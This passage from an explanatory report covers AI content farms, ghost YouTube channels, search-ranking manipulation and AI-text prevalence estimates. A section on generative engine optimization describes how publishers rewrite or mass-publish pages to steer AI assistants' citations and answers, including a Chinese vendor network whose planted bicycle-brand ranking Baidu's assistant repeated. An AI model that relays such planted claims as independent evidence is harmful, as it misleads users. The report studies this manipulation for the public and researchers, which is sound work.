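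The operators could see much more. A tracking dashboard with the Casgains name on it labeled the channels "anti-Dem" and showed that one channel's audience was 85 percent American, 80 percent male and 80 percent over 55. Chan also wrote that X treated a subject as breaking news if 26 accounts used the same hashtag within ten minutes. He said he had tested this nine times.

One actor's career shows that the politics may have mattered little. As the host of "Felmon's Talk Show", he attacked Donald Trump. Fewer of the videos were becoming popular by May, when the channel stopped posting. A few weeks later he was attacking Democrats on a pro-Trump channel called New York Reports. Riddance found links between Felmon's channel and Chan's network, but Chan denies any connection with New York Reports, so the actor may have found a new client.

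The network's videos also look profitable. They collected about 45 million views in roughly five months, or nine million a month. Tani estimates that an audience of that size can bring in tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. If the income was between $10,000 and $100,000 a month, YouTube paid roughly $1 to $11 per thousand views. At those rates, recovering the $26 paid to the actor would take between 2,300 and 23,400 views, and several of the videos had about 250,000. Scripts and editing would add to the cost.

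Chan said his company had more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts, and did not use AI-generated news anchors. After the report appeared, YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). Chan confirmed the details of the reporting but called it a "hit piece" and said the videos expressed political beliefs. He had earlier written that he lost 95 percent of his channels in one January, and that no single problem would bring the business down.

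### What the owners designed and what keeps recurring

The first sign of a market discovery is a result that nobody planned. AutoBait, Brown Brothers Media and Chan's network each had owners with a plan, so none of them alone shows this sign. Some features look like the owners' designs, such as the wording of AutoBait's prompts and its preference for women over 30. Brown Brothers Media bought dozens of publications, which took money and staff that most content farms lack.

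The second sign, that the tactics persist because they pay, is clearest on YouTube, where operators could switch subjects to follow the views. AutoBait is obviously designed to earn ad income, but no one has seen what its operators do when that income falls. The evidence from Brown Brothers Media is mixed. Google appeared to act against its sites after Futurism's investigation, and Brown Brothers soon stopped publishing, but it could have been reacting to the loss of readers, the bad publicity or both. If it did drop its invented bylines in May, it gave up one tactic while readers were still coming, although reporters may already have been asking questions.

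The evidence is strongest for the third sign, that a tactic spreads or separate operators repeatedly arrive at it. Invented writers appear far beyond Space Daily. *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down* (Harrison Dupré) reports that they made up the entire staff of the South Florida Standard, which called itself an independent local newspaper. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach found the same thing on French news sites, and *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that just under 300 operators are behind most of these sites. Fake chefs appear on recipe pages. One owner is unlikely to be behind all of these, though some owners may have learned from the same guides or bought sites from the same freelancers.

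Content farms also use familiar site names. AutoBait revived abandoned ones, Brown Brothers Media bought ones still in use, and Synthetic Echo imitated famous ones. In a related case, one AI-assisted reporter now produces most of the articles on the business site Quartz, at more than 50 a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). Quartz filled an established site cheaply without inventing an expert, and volume alone does not show that its articles mislead anyone.

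YouTube channels use the same format with different subjects. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes AI news channels that gained more than five million views before YouTube removed most of them. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used the war in Ukraine as its subject. Indicator found 26 channels using false claims and AI to profit from the trial of the music producer Sean Combs. One of them, Pak Gov Update, did noticeably better after it switched to the trial, and a video with an invented quotation from the rapper Jay-Z reached 113,000 views.

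## How search engines and AI answer services are gamed

Content farms do best when they don't have to pay for readers, and search engines send them many for free. A search engine cannot directly observe whether a page will help the person searching, so it ranks pages by signals that usually go with usefulness. Search companies keep their exact formulas secret, but the main kinds of signal are well known, and publishers have found ways to game each one.

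*Relevance* is how closely a page matches the search. Older methods count the search terms on the page and give rare words extra weight. Newer ones convert the search and the page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a page about car repair can match a search for "fix my automobile". Publishers respond by writing a page for every phrase people might type. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 AI-written sites that shared one advertising account. Each covered a single narrow keyword, such as eggs, in at least 8,000 posts, all credited to one invented author.

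*Links* work as votes. In PageRank, the formula Google started with, each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a link is worth most when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. Publishers can buy links or build sites to provide them. He and Govindan also found 32 AI-written sites that looked identical, carried no advertising, and linked to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to raise their search rankings.

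A site's *reputation* helps an engine evaluate new pages that nobody has linked to yet, but someone who buys the site's web address can acquire its reputation too. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Engines can also learn from *user behavior*, such as which results people click, but a misleading title can attract clicks too.

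### Copying the winner

Publishers game search engines in a repeating cycle. They test variations of their pages, and other publishers copy the ones that rise in the rankings. Then the search company changes its ranking rules, and publishers start testing again.

*White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025) describes ranking competitions that researchers have used to study the testing and copying. Students assigned the same search query each write a short document, and a program ranks the documents using a hidden formula. The students see the ranking and one another's documents, then revise their own for the next round. One set of competitions covered 31 queries, with five or six students on each.

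Students who lose ranking competitions tend to make their documents more like the winner's, the kind of imitation Alchian expected under uncertainty. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same imitation in competitions between AI agents and in mixed ones, with documents growing more alike. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that real web pages also became more like the previous top result, although the researchers could not tell whether the pages' owners were competing for those searches.

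*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that when authors want one document to rank well for several queries, there may be no equilibrium. In that case, someone can always gain by rewriting their document, so the copying and testing could continue indefinitely even if the search engine never changed its rules.

Bardas and colleagues also had AI bots based on GPT-4o compete for search rank against students who did not know they were competing with software. The researchers showed the bots past rankings and told them to stay close to the original document. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise in rank, one bot averaged 0.098 per round, while its student rivals averaged 0.029. A second bot averaged 0.05, while its student rivals averaged −0.013. Paid reviewers judged 80 percent of each bot's documents relevant, compared with about 65 percent of the students'. One bot did worse than the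 students on quality, and the other did better.

Optimizing a page for rank doesn't have to ruin it, at least when the instructions forbid straying far from the source. AutoBait's article prompt had no such restriction. Operators with good ranking data may have an advantage over those who only ask a chatbot for help, because in *RLRF* (2025), agents trained on ranking results beat agents that relied on prompts alone.

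### A year of product reviews

The ranking formula stayed fixed in those competitions. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a search engine changes its ranking to counter manipulation. The study followed 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", collecting the top 20 results from Google (through a privacy service called Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time.

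Product reviews are a tempting target for gaming because many contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys through them. Readers often trust a page because it ranks highly in search results, so a site may gain more from improving its rank than from testing the products it reviews.

In searches for reviews, pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of the results from Google, 42 percent from Bing and 41 percent from DuckDuckGo. The figure was 18 percent for ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages only by their words and that nobody has a reason to game, although it also found fewer reviews. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison than a large sample of the web, where the figure was about 2 percent. Comparing the search engines with that sample exaggerates the problem, because a search for reviews should return more reviews than a random sample contains.

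Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but it compares averages for each of 20 positions, so it is weak evidence about any single page. Bevendorff and colleagues treat repetitive wording as a sign of low quality, but it is an indirect one, because long texts repeat more words and a plainly written review can be excellent. They also classified 45 sites that appeared often in Google's results, which is more direct evidence of quality. They judged only one to be a dedicated site with real product tests, and 11 to be spam or review farms.

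Several spam sites vanished after Google's updates of August and September 2022, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply. The links then crept back until the next update. Some sites began as plausible review pages and later switched to copied Amazon listings. On Bing, the number of links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023, from a higher starting point. The paper's findings on Google are therefore mixed. Google ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than it started with, but wording became more repetitive on all three engines.

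Later evidence also suggests that updates can reshuffle results without making them much better. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared results from October 2023 with results from March 2024. Google released three broad updates and two aimed at spam during that period. Only about 36 percent of the pages returned for a search in October still appeared in March, yet the average quality of the sites had barely changed. Results on particular subjects could still have improved without moving the average much.

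Google's spam policies already prohibit many of these tactics, and the company released two more spam updates in August and September 2026. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September Google has shown altered results to suspected rank trackers, the tools publishers use to check their positions. Estimates of the share of pages affected range from 5 to 20 percent, depending on the tracker. If the reports are right, the altered results would make it harder for publishers to tell which variation worked.

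### Machine-written sites in search results

Bevendorff and colleagues finished collecting data before AI-written sites became common. A study by He and Govindan measured these sites directly. Between February and August 2025, they ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, using titles from the website wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results for each.

Programs that detect AI text often misjudge a single page, so the researchers scored 15 pages from each site and judged the site by all the scores together. In tests, this method wrongly flagged about one human-written site in 800 and missed 1 to 3 percent of AI-written ones. It classed 13.6 percent of the sites in Bing's results as mostly machine-written. About 44 percent of searches had at least one such site in the top ten results. The mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing was hardly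 demoting them.

These figures cover the 18,169 sites that had enough readable prose, out of about 59,000 in the results. The method also fails on text from the newest models. It caught none of the 67 sites that the researchers built with a commercial AI tool in September 2026. The true share in 2025 was probably higher than 13.6 percent, and a survey today would need a better detector.

The operators of machine-written sites seem to care less than others about keeping readers. Across all the machine-written sites He and Govindan examined, including many from outside Bing's results, 3.1 percent had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6 percent of other sites. That fits the earlier argument that an operator has little reason to test a site's recipes if its readers never return. A machine-written guide to unblocking a sink may still be correct, and in the Bing results machine-written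 sites were about as likely as others to have a clear financial motive.

It is harder to establish how many people read such sites. Flynn and Fischer reported that monthly ad requests from AI slop pages rose from 184 million to 834 million between January and September 2026, based on data from DoubleVerify, which sells ad verification. One visitor can also generate many ad requests. If every visitor opened ten slides with eight ad spaces each, as in the AutoBait example, 834 million requests would mean only about ten million visits. Requests can rise because pages carry more ads, or because DoubleVerify recognizes more slop sites. The company does report that traffic to these sites quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so some of the growth is probably real.

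### How an AI answer service chooses its sources

When someone asks an AI assistant for the best road bike, the assistant turns the question into one or more web searches, retrieves some pages and passes their text to a language model. The model writes a single answer and cites some of the pages, so the user may never see a list of search results. To influence the answer, a publisher has to get a page retrieved and then get the model to use it.

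Most research on generative engine optimization (GEO) concerns the model's use of pages it already has. The 2024 paper that introduced the term, by Aggarwal and colleagues, tested nine ways of rewriting a page, including adding quotations, adding statistics, citing sources, simplifying the language and repeating keywords. Its main measure of visibility credits a page for each sentence in the answer that cites it:

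credit = words in the sentence × position weight ÷ number of citations in the sentence

A 20-word sentence that cites two pages gives each page credit for ten words. This credit is then weighted by position, with earlier sentences counting more. The paper found that quotations, statistics and citations could raise visibility substantially.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nine rewrites on newer models and added others. Each question came with five pages, so an equal split would give each page about 20 percent of the credit.

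| Change to one page | Share of credit, gpt-oss-120b | Share of credit, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| Add statistics | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Add quotations | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| Cite sources | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| Shorten | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| Repeat keywords | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Use technical terms | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| Combination chosen after reading rival pages | 32.6% | 29.6% |

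No single change gained more than three or four percentage points, and some helped with one model but not the other. Adding statistics or quotations helped with both. These additions can make a page more useful, but a model told to add a statistic may invent one, and the page gets credit under this measure whether or not the statistic is real.

The shares always add up to 100 percent, so a page can gain only if others lose, and competitors' efforts largely cancel out, as in the clickbait model. If all five owners improve their pages equally, each is back at 20 percent despite the work of rewriting. Sourirajan and colleagues found that the gains shrank as more rivals optimized, until a page with only one change was less visible than if nobody had optimized.

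Laboratory results can overstate what a publisher could achieve on the open web. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports putting a chosen product among an assistant's top five recommendations 91 percent of the time, but the researchers altered text that the search had already retrieved. Sourirajan and colleagues cite a benchmark called SAGEO Arena, in which pages must first get through retrieval and ranking, and changes that work without those steps often fail.

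*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many publishers repeatedly optimizing their pages. A Gemini model ranked the pages for each question. A statistical program then identified the five features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth of pages. In each round, a GPT model rewrote about 29 percent of the other pages to match the top pages on those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A Claude model judged quality separately.

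After 20 rounds of the simulation, a page's resemblance to the winning pages predicted its quality less well in all six subject areas. For general web questions, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. It fell much less, or not at all, when pages moved toward randomly chosen features instead, so rewriting alone does not explain the change. The simulation shows how a signal can become less useful for judging quality once everyone optimizes for it, even if the ranking program stays the same. It does not show that optimization makes pages worse, since average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose for retail.

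### A business that writes for AI assistants

Some companies already sell this kind of influence. To study one such operation in China, Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for others that promoted the same clients at the same times. They analyzed 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms and attributed about 466,000 promotional articles to them.

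The accounts had almost no human audience. On the video platform Bilibili, which also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. Many had names that sounded like news outlets and reposted news between promotions. Their main format was a ranked list that answered a shopper's question and put the client first. Such lists rose from 16 to 57 percent of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts between 2024 and 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

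Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle maker, and many ranked it as king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

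Network accounts wrote 4.5 percent of the pages that nine Chinese and American assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20 percent, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions, assistants named the client in 52 percent of answers and a leading brand outside the network in 68 percent.

This evidence doesn't prove that the articles work. Clients who published more were not named more often, and some appeared in nearly every answer while others almost never did. Assistants named the client in 59 percent of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15 percent of other answers, but a well-known brand would appear in both pages and answers anyway.

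The vendor's accounts are coordinated, so they are not independent optimizers, but its clients are separate businesses that each pay for their own promotion. The network also adapted much as search spammers do. In March 2026, a national television broadcast exposed GEO marketing, with ranked lists as the example. Titles promising a ranking fell from 50 percent of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles that asked or answered a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, then switched within days. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" position.

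### AI answers built on AI-written pages

An AI assistant can base its answer on text that another AI model wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four services. They could read 19,154 of the pages cited in the answers, and a detector called Pangram classified about 16 percent of them as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

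Pangram made no mistakes on 200 older human texts but missed about 31 percent of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, so the true share may be higher. The pages came from 1,754 sites, two-thirds of which contributed only one page each. Some were on US government sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether any of the pages were inaccurate or written to influence an assistant.

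Rijo (2026) reports in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* that 25.4 percent of citations in English-language shopping answers led to pages that disclosed affiliate links or another commercial interest. GetCited, the agency that produced the figure, sells placements in such articles. The figure may include honest reviewers, who also use affiliate links, and it would have missed the undisclosed promotions in the Chinese network.

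Together, these practices can form a loop. A vendor publishes a claim on many accounts, and an assistant repeats it. The vendor can then ask the same question again, see which articles the assistant cites, and write more like them. A blogger who uses the assistant for research may also repeat the claim in good faith, giving the assistant another source. None of these studies traced a claim through the whole loop, but Tang and colleagues observed part of it. One of the pages Wenxin cited for the bicycle hierarchy shared a 2,630-character passage with an article from the network. A reader who checked both references would have found that they supported the answer, without learning that they were not independent.

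The vendors also benefit from the loop. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to recommend a GEO company, 21 of 25 answers included at least one company that advertised through the network.

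## How much AI content there is and what it damages

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things, and partly because they used different detection software. Detectors miss some AI writing and flag some human writing, so the share of pages they flag differs from the share that AI wrote.

### From flagged pages to AI pages

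*Prevalence* is the true share of pages that contain AI text. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of those pages that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine how many pages the detector flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. If AI wrote 5 percent of pages, the detector correctly flags 4.5 percent of all pages. It also wrongly flags 3 percent of the human-written pages, which is another 2.85 percent of all pages, so it flags 7.35 percent in total.

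| True share of AI pages | Flagged share | Share of flagged pages that really are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.35% | 61% |
| 24% | 23.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |

This detector overstates the AI share when the true share is below about 23 percent and understates it above that. At 24 percent, false positives and false negatives almost cancel, so the estimate would be nearly right by luck.

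Researchers can also run the formula backwards. If the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, then

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

When this detector flags 10 percent of pages, the true share is about 8 percent. That estimate depends on the detector's error rates for the pages in question. The true share would be about 10 percent if the false-positive rate were 1 percent, and about 6 percent if it were 4.5 percent.

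### A quarter of substantial web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for both kinds of error. They sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive built from regular scans of the web. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. A detector called Open Pangram scored every page, and a second one, Binoculars, scored those containing English.

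Few people published AI text before 2022, so the researchers treated flags on older pages as mistakes. They had set Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1 percent of the human-written English texts in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, perhaps because something in the page templates triggered them. The researchers used text they knew came from AI to estimate how much AI text the detectors missed.

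After these corrections, they estimated that 23.6 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The share was 32.8 percent among English-only pages and 17.0 percent among pages with no English. Pages on .com addresses had the highest share, 29.5 percent, while those on .edu and .gov had about 6 percent each.

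Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites into six tiers by their PageRank link scores. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the best-connected tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the least connected tier. The bottom two tiers accounted for 78.8 percent of the rise since December 2021, largely because they hold 70.5 percent of the pages. The AI share also rose more in those two tiers, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the others.

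The sites in the bottom tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A page that the dog walker tidied up with a chatbot would count toward the total just as a content farm's article does. The 23.6 percent therefore measures how widely people use AI to write, and only some of that writing is slop.

The published range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent also understates the uncertainty in the estimate. It comes from a statistical model in which the detectors' accuracy shifted once, after 2021, as new AI models appeared. Other versions with this assumption gave between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. A version with no shift gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let accuracy change gradually, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on the settings. When a detector flags more pages, the data alone cannot show whether AI text has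 become more common or the detector has started making more mistakes.

The second detector, Binoculars, caught between 34 and 73 percent of AI text in the test collections but agreed with only 8 to 13 percent of Open Pangram's flags on recent web pages, so the estimate relies mainly on Open Pangram. The comparisons between groups of sites are more reliable. In every version of the estimate that allowed for both a shift in detector accuracy and a change in AI use over time, AI text was most common on poorly connected sites and on .com addresses.

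A detector error that hardly affects results across millions of texts can still hurt an individual writer. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI.

### Why other studies get 10, 35 or 50 percent

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. It found signs of AI writing on 10 percent of the English pages in a July 2026 sample and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

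*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages as they first appeared in the Internet Archive. It took one page per site, so a content farm with 8,000 articles counted the same as a personal blog. It then ran a commercial version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, on each page's longest paragraph. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35 percent of new English sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

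The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined about 55,000 articles and listicles and averaged the results of three detectors. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated was 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6 percent in early 2025, and 49.9 percent in early 2026.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Date | AI share |
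|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages in the sample | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | One page from each newly archived English site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2026 | 50% |

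Part of the difference arises because some figures measure a *stock*, everything online at a given moment, and others measure a *flow*, what people have recently added. For example, a web might start with 1,000 human-written pages and gain 200 a year, 35 percent of them written by AI. After two years, AI would have written 140 of the 1,400 pages, or 10 percent of the stock, even though its share of new pages was 35 percent throughout. After five years, its share of the stock would be 17.5 percent.

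The estimates also depend on which pages are sampled. Search Engine Journal points out that Pew included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for an AI writer, while Graphite counted only articles. For newspapers, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American articles from the summer of 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9 percent, mostly at small local papers.

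Pew Research Center's 35 percent figure is an average across pages from nearly four years, including the early months when few people used ChatGPT to write, so the share among the newest pages is probably higher. Pew notes that its figure matches the other 35 percent figure, but because of this difference the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Pew's 10 percent is also much lower than the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages a month later. They excluded pages with little text and corrected for AI writing that their detector missed, which together explain much of the gap. They estimate that without the text requirement, their detector would have flagged between 13 and 19 percent of English pages, which is still above Pew's figure. Pew may have used a stricter cutoff, which would miss more AI text. Its detector flagged only about 1 percent of .com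 pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 5.2 percent in the larger study.

The AI share of all pages can grow while the AI share of new articles stays steady, as in the imaginary web. But growth in the imaginary web slows from 5.8 points in the first year to 4.2 in the second, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up. People may be adding AI text to other kinds of pages, such as business sites, or using AI to rewrite old ones. They may also be publishing more in total.

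Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers learning that AI articles do poorly in search. It reports separately that such articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. If that explanation is right, the plateau shows a tactic spreading less as its benefit shrinks. But search engines differ, and He and Govindan's study of how-to searches found mostly machine-written sites throughout Bing's results.

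The plateau could also come from the detectors. Graphite tested them on articles that three AI models wrote from a summary, and the detectors missed fewer than 2 percent on average. It did not test AI drafts that a person had edited. If the true share of AI articles rose from 50 to 60 percent while sensitivity fell from 98 to 82 percent, a detector with a 2 percent false-positive rate would flag half of all articles both times.

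Pew counted features that are common in AI writing, a method that doesn't depend on a detector. Em dashes (long dashes) appeared about twice as often in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the use of words such as "delve" and "interplay" more than doubled. People may have picked up these habits from AI, so the counts can't show what share of text is AI-written, but they make it unlikely that detector error explains the whole rise.

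### How many content farms there are

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counts "AI content farms", its term for sites that mass-produce AI-written and often inaccurate information for advertising money or propaganda. It finds them with Pangram's detector, and analysts review the sites. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports 3,006 such sites as of March 17, 2026. According to The Decoder, the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

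A doubling to 3,000 is only about 125 new sites a month, so either the growth accelerated or NewsGuard got better at finding farms. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and platforms, which gives it a reason to look for more. Its count is still far below the more than 15,000 fake news sites that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found, mostly in France. The totals differ this much because they depend on the definition and on how hard somebody looks. There are also fewer operators than sites, since one network such as AutoBait can run 200 of them.

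The 3,006 farms NewsGuard has found would be about one in 30,000 of the roughly 90 million web domains in the link graph that Visokay and colleagues used. Even if NewsGuard has found only one farm in a hundred, farms would be about one in 300 domains. They publish far more pages than a typical site, so their share of AI text is larger than their share of sites, but nobody has measured it.

### What has happened to quality

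Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become worse in several ways as its share of AI text grew. In their survey of American adults, 75 percent leaned toward agreeing that they encounter false information more often as AI content spreads. They then compared the amount of AI text in each monthly sample of pages with measures of that month's quality.

The researchers found that the range of meaning across the pages had narrowed. They scored each pair of pages for similarity, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. Months with more AI text had higher average similarity, with a correlation of 0.47. The score was 0.070 between AI pages, 33 percent higher than the 0.053 between other pages. Both numbers are close to zero, so two AI pages picked at random still had little in common.

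The tone also became more cheerful. AI pages averaged 0.70 for positive sentiment, and other pages averaged 0.34. Some of this difference may reflect who uses AI, because a page advertising a hair salon is likely to be upbeat whoever writes it.

An AI model also picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid reviewers looked for evidence on them. False claims, however, were not significantly more common in months with more AI text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19).

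This is a weak test. Each reviewer checked five articles, so the study covered at most 250, or about seven a month. With so few articles, random variation in the monthly error rate could easily hide a real increase. The researchers also counted a claim as false only if a reviewer found evidence against it. If AutoBait's slideshow described a woman who ignored a mole, nobody could refute the story because she doesn't exist. The test didn't compare AI pages directly with human ones either, so it can't rule out that some farms publish a great deal of false information.

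The study also found no significant change in writing style, links to outside sources or how repetitive pages were. Its finding on meaning may not apply to every kind of text. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI rewriting can make news more varied in meaning but leave out where the information came from.

Some researchers worry that future AI models will get worse by training on pages that earlier models wrote, an effect known as *model collapse*. In *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Klein says that current models owe their intelligence to what people put on the web without AI's help. Experiments have produced model collapse by repeatedly training models on AI output, but Dolezal and colleagues say it is still unknown whether it also happens when the text comes from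 many different models, as it does on the web.

### When volume alone does the damage

The volume of AI content also causes problems outside search results, even when each document is accurate. Employers, journal editors and software maintainers have to choose from more submissions than they can examine thoroughly. Many have relied on the effort of writing a submission to discourage weak ones. AI removes much of that effort but leaves most of the work of checking, so each sender saves time but adds to the reviewers' work.

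#### Job applications

A carefully tailored application used to be a *signal*, a visible clue to a quality an employer cannot observe directly. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and 16 of the strong ones and 16 of the other 80 write a tailored letter. An employer who interviews only people with tailored letters has a 50% chance of meeting a strong applicant in each interview. Once AI tailors a letter for everybody, the chance falls to 20%, the same as picking applicants at random.

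Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect of language models on Freelancer.com, where people bid for jobs with written proposals. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose proposals closely fitted the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

The researchers then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Because the simulation is an extreme case, these figures indicate how much the signal had been worth, not how many people lost work.

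*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also used data from Freelancer.com, from when the platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool got more callbacks, so using it made sense for each of them. But the link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by about half, and employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs.

The loss of this signal harms able workers when employers overlook them, and it harms employers when they hire the wrong person. Judging applicants by past jobs instead probably harms capable newcomers most, since they have little besides a letter to show. But some good workers write poorly or in a second language, and a tool that improves their letters may help employers judge them more fairly.

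#### Research papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large public collection of health data from the United States. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of papers that each use NHANES to relate one factor, such as a nutrient, to one health condition. This design is often unsuitable because most conditions have several causes that interact. It is also easy to repeat with a different factor or condition, which suits *paper mills*, businesses that produce papers for researchers who need publications.

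Suchak and colleagues found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by October 9 (cited in Ide and Nakayama, 2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*). They attribute the rise partly to AI and paper mills. The counts alone can't show how many authors used AI, because conveniently formatted data also makes papers quicker to produce.

Here, a statistically significant result from a respected dataset has lost value as a signal. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. If they test 1,000 pairs of factors and conditions that have no connection, about 50 will look significant. A single team that ran all 1,000 tests would be expected to demand stronger evidence for each. But if 1,000 teams test one pair each, no team has an obvious reason to do so, and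 the 50 or so that get a significant result write papers that are all wrong, even if every team is honest.

Much of the burden falls on editors and peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) cites reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the review process at some journals. Ide and Nakayama report that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, no longer consider studies based on this dataset unless they include additional research. This protects reviewers, but it also prevents careful researchers from publishing there using the public data alone.

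#### Security reports

Curl is a free tool that a huge number of programs and devices use to transfer data. The project used to pay bounties for finding security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. A detailed report was once a fair sign that its author had studied the code, but a language model can now write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

A sender who spends a dollar's worth of effort on each report can expect to profit if more than one in 500 earns even the smallest bounty. The time the project spends on the other 499 is an externality that the sender ignores. Maintainers cannot safely dismiss a report at a glance, because a real flaw could put many users at risk.

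Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, and that the rate later fell to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes two hours to check, finding a real flaw would take 12 hours at the old rate and 50 hours at a rate of one in 25. A team with only 20 hours could check 10 of those 25 reports, giving it a 40 percent chance of reaching the real one. Fake reports can therefore leave software less secure by taking up the time needed to find real flaws.

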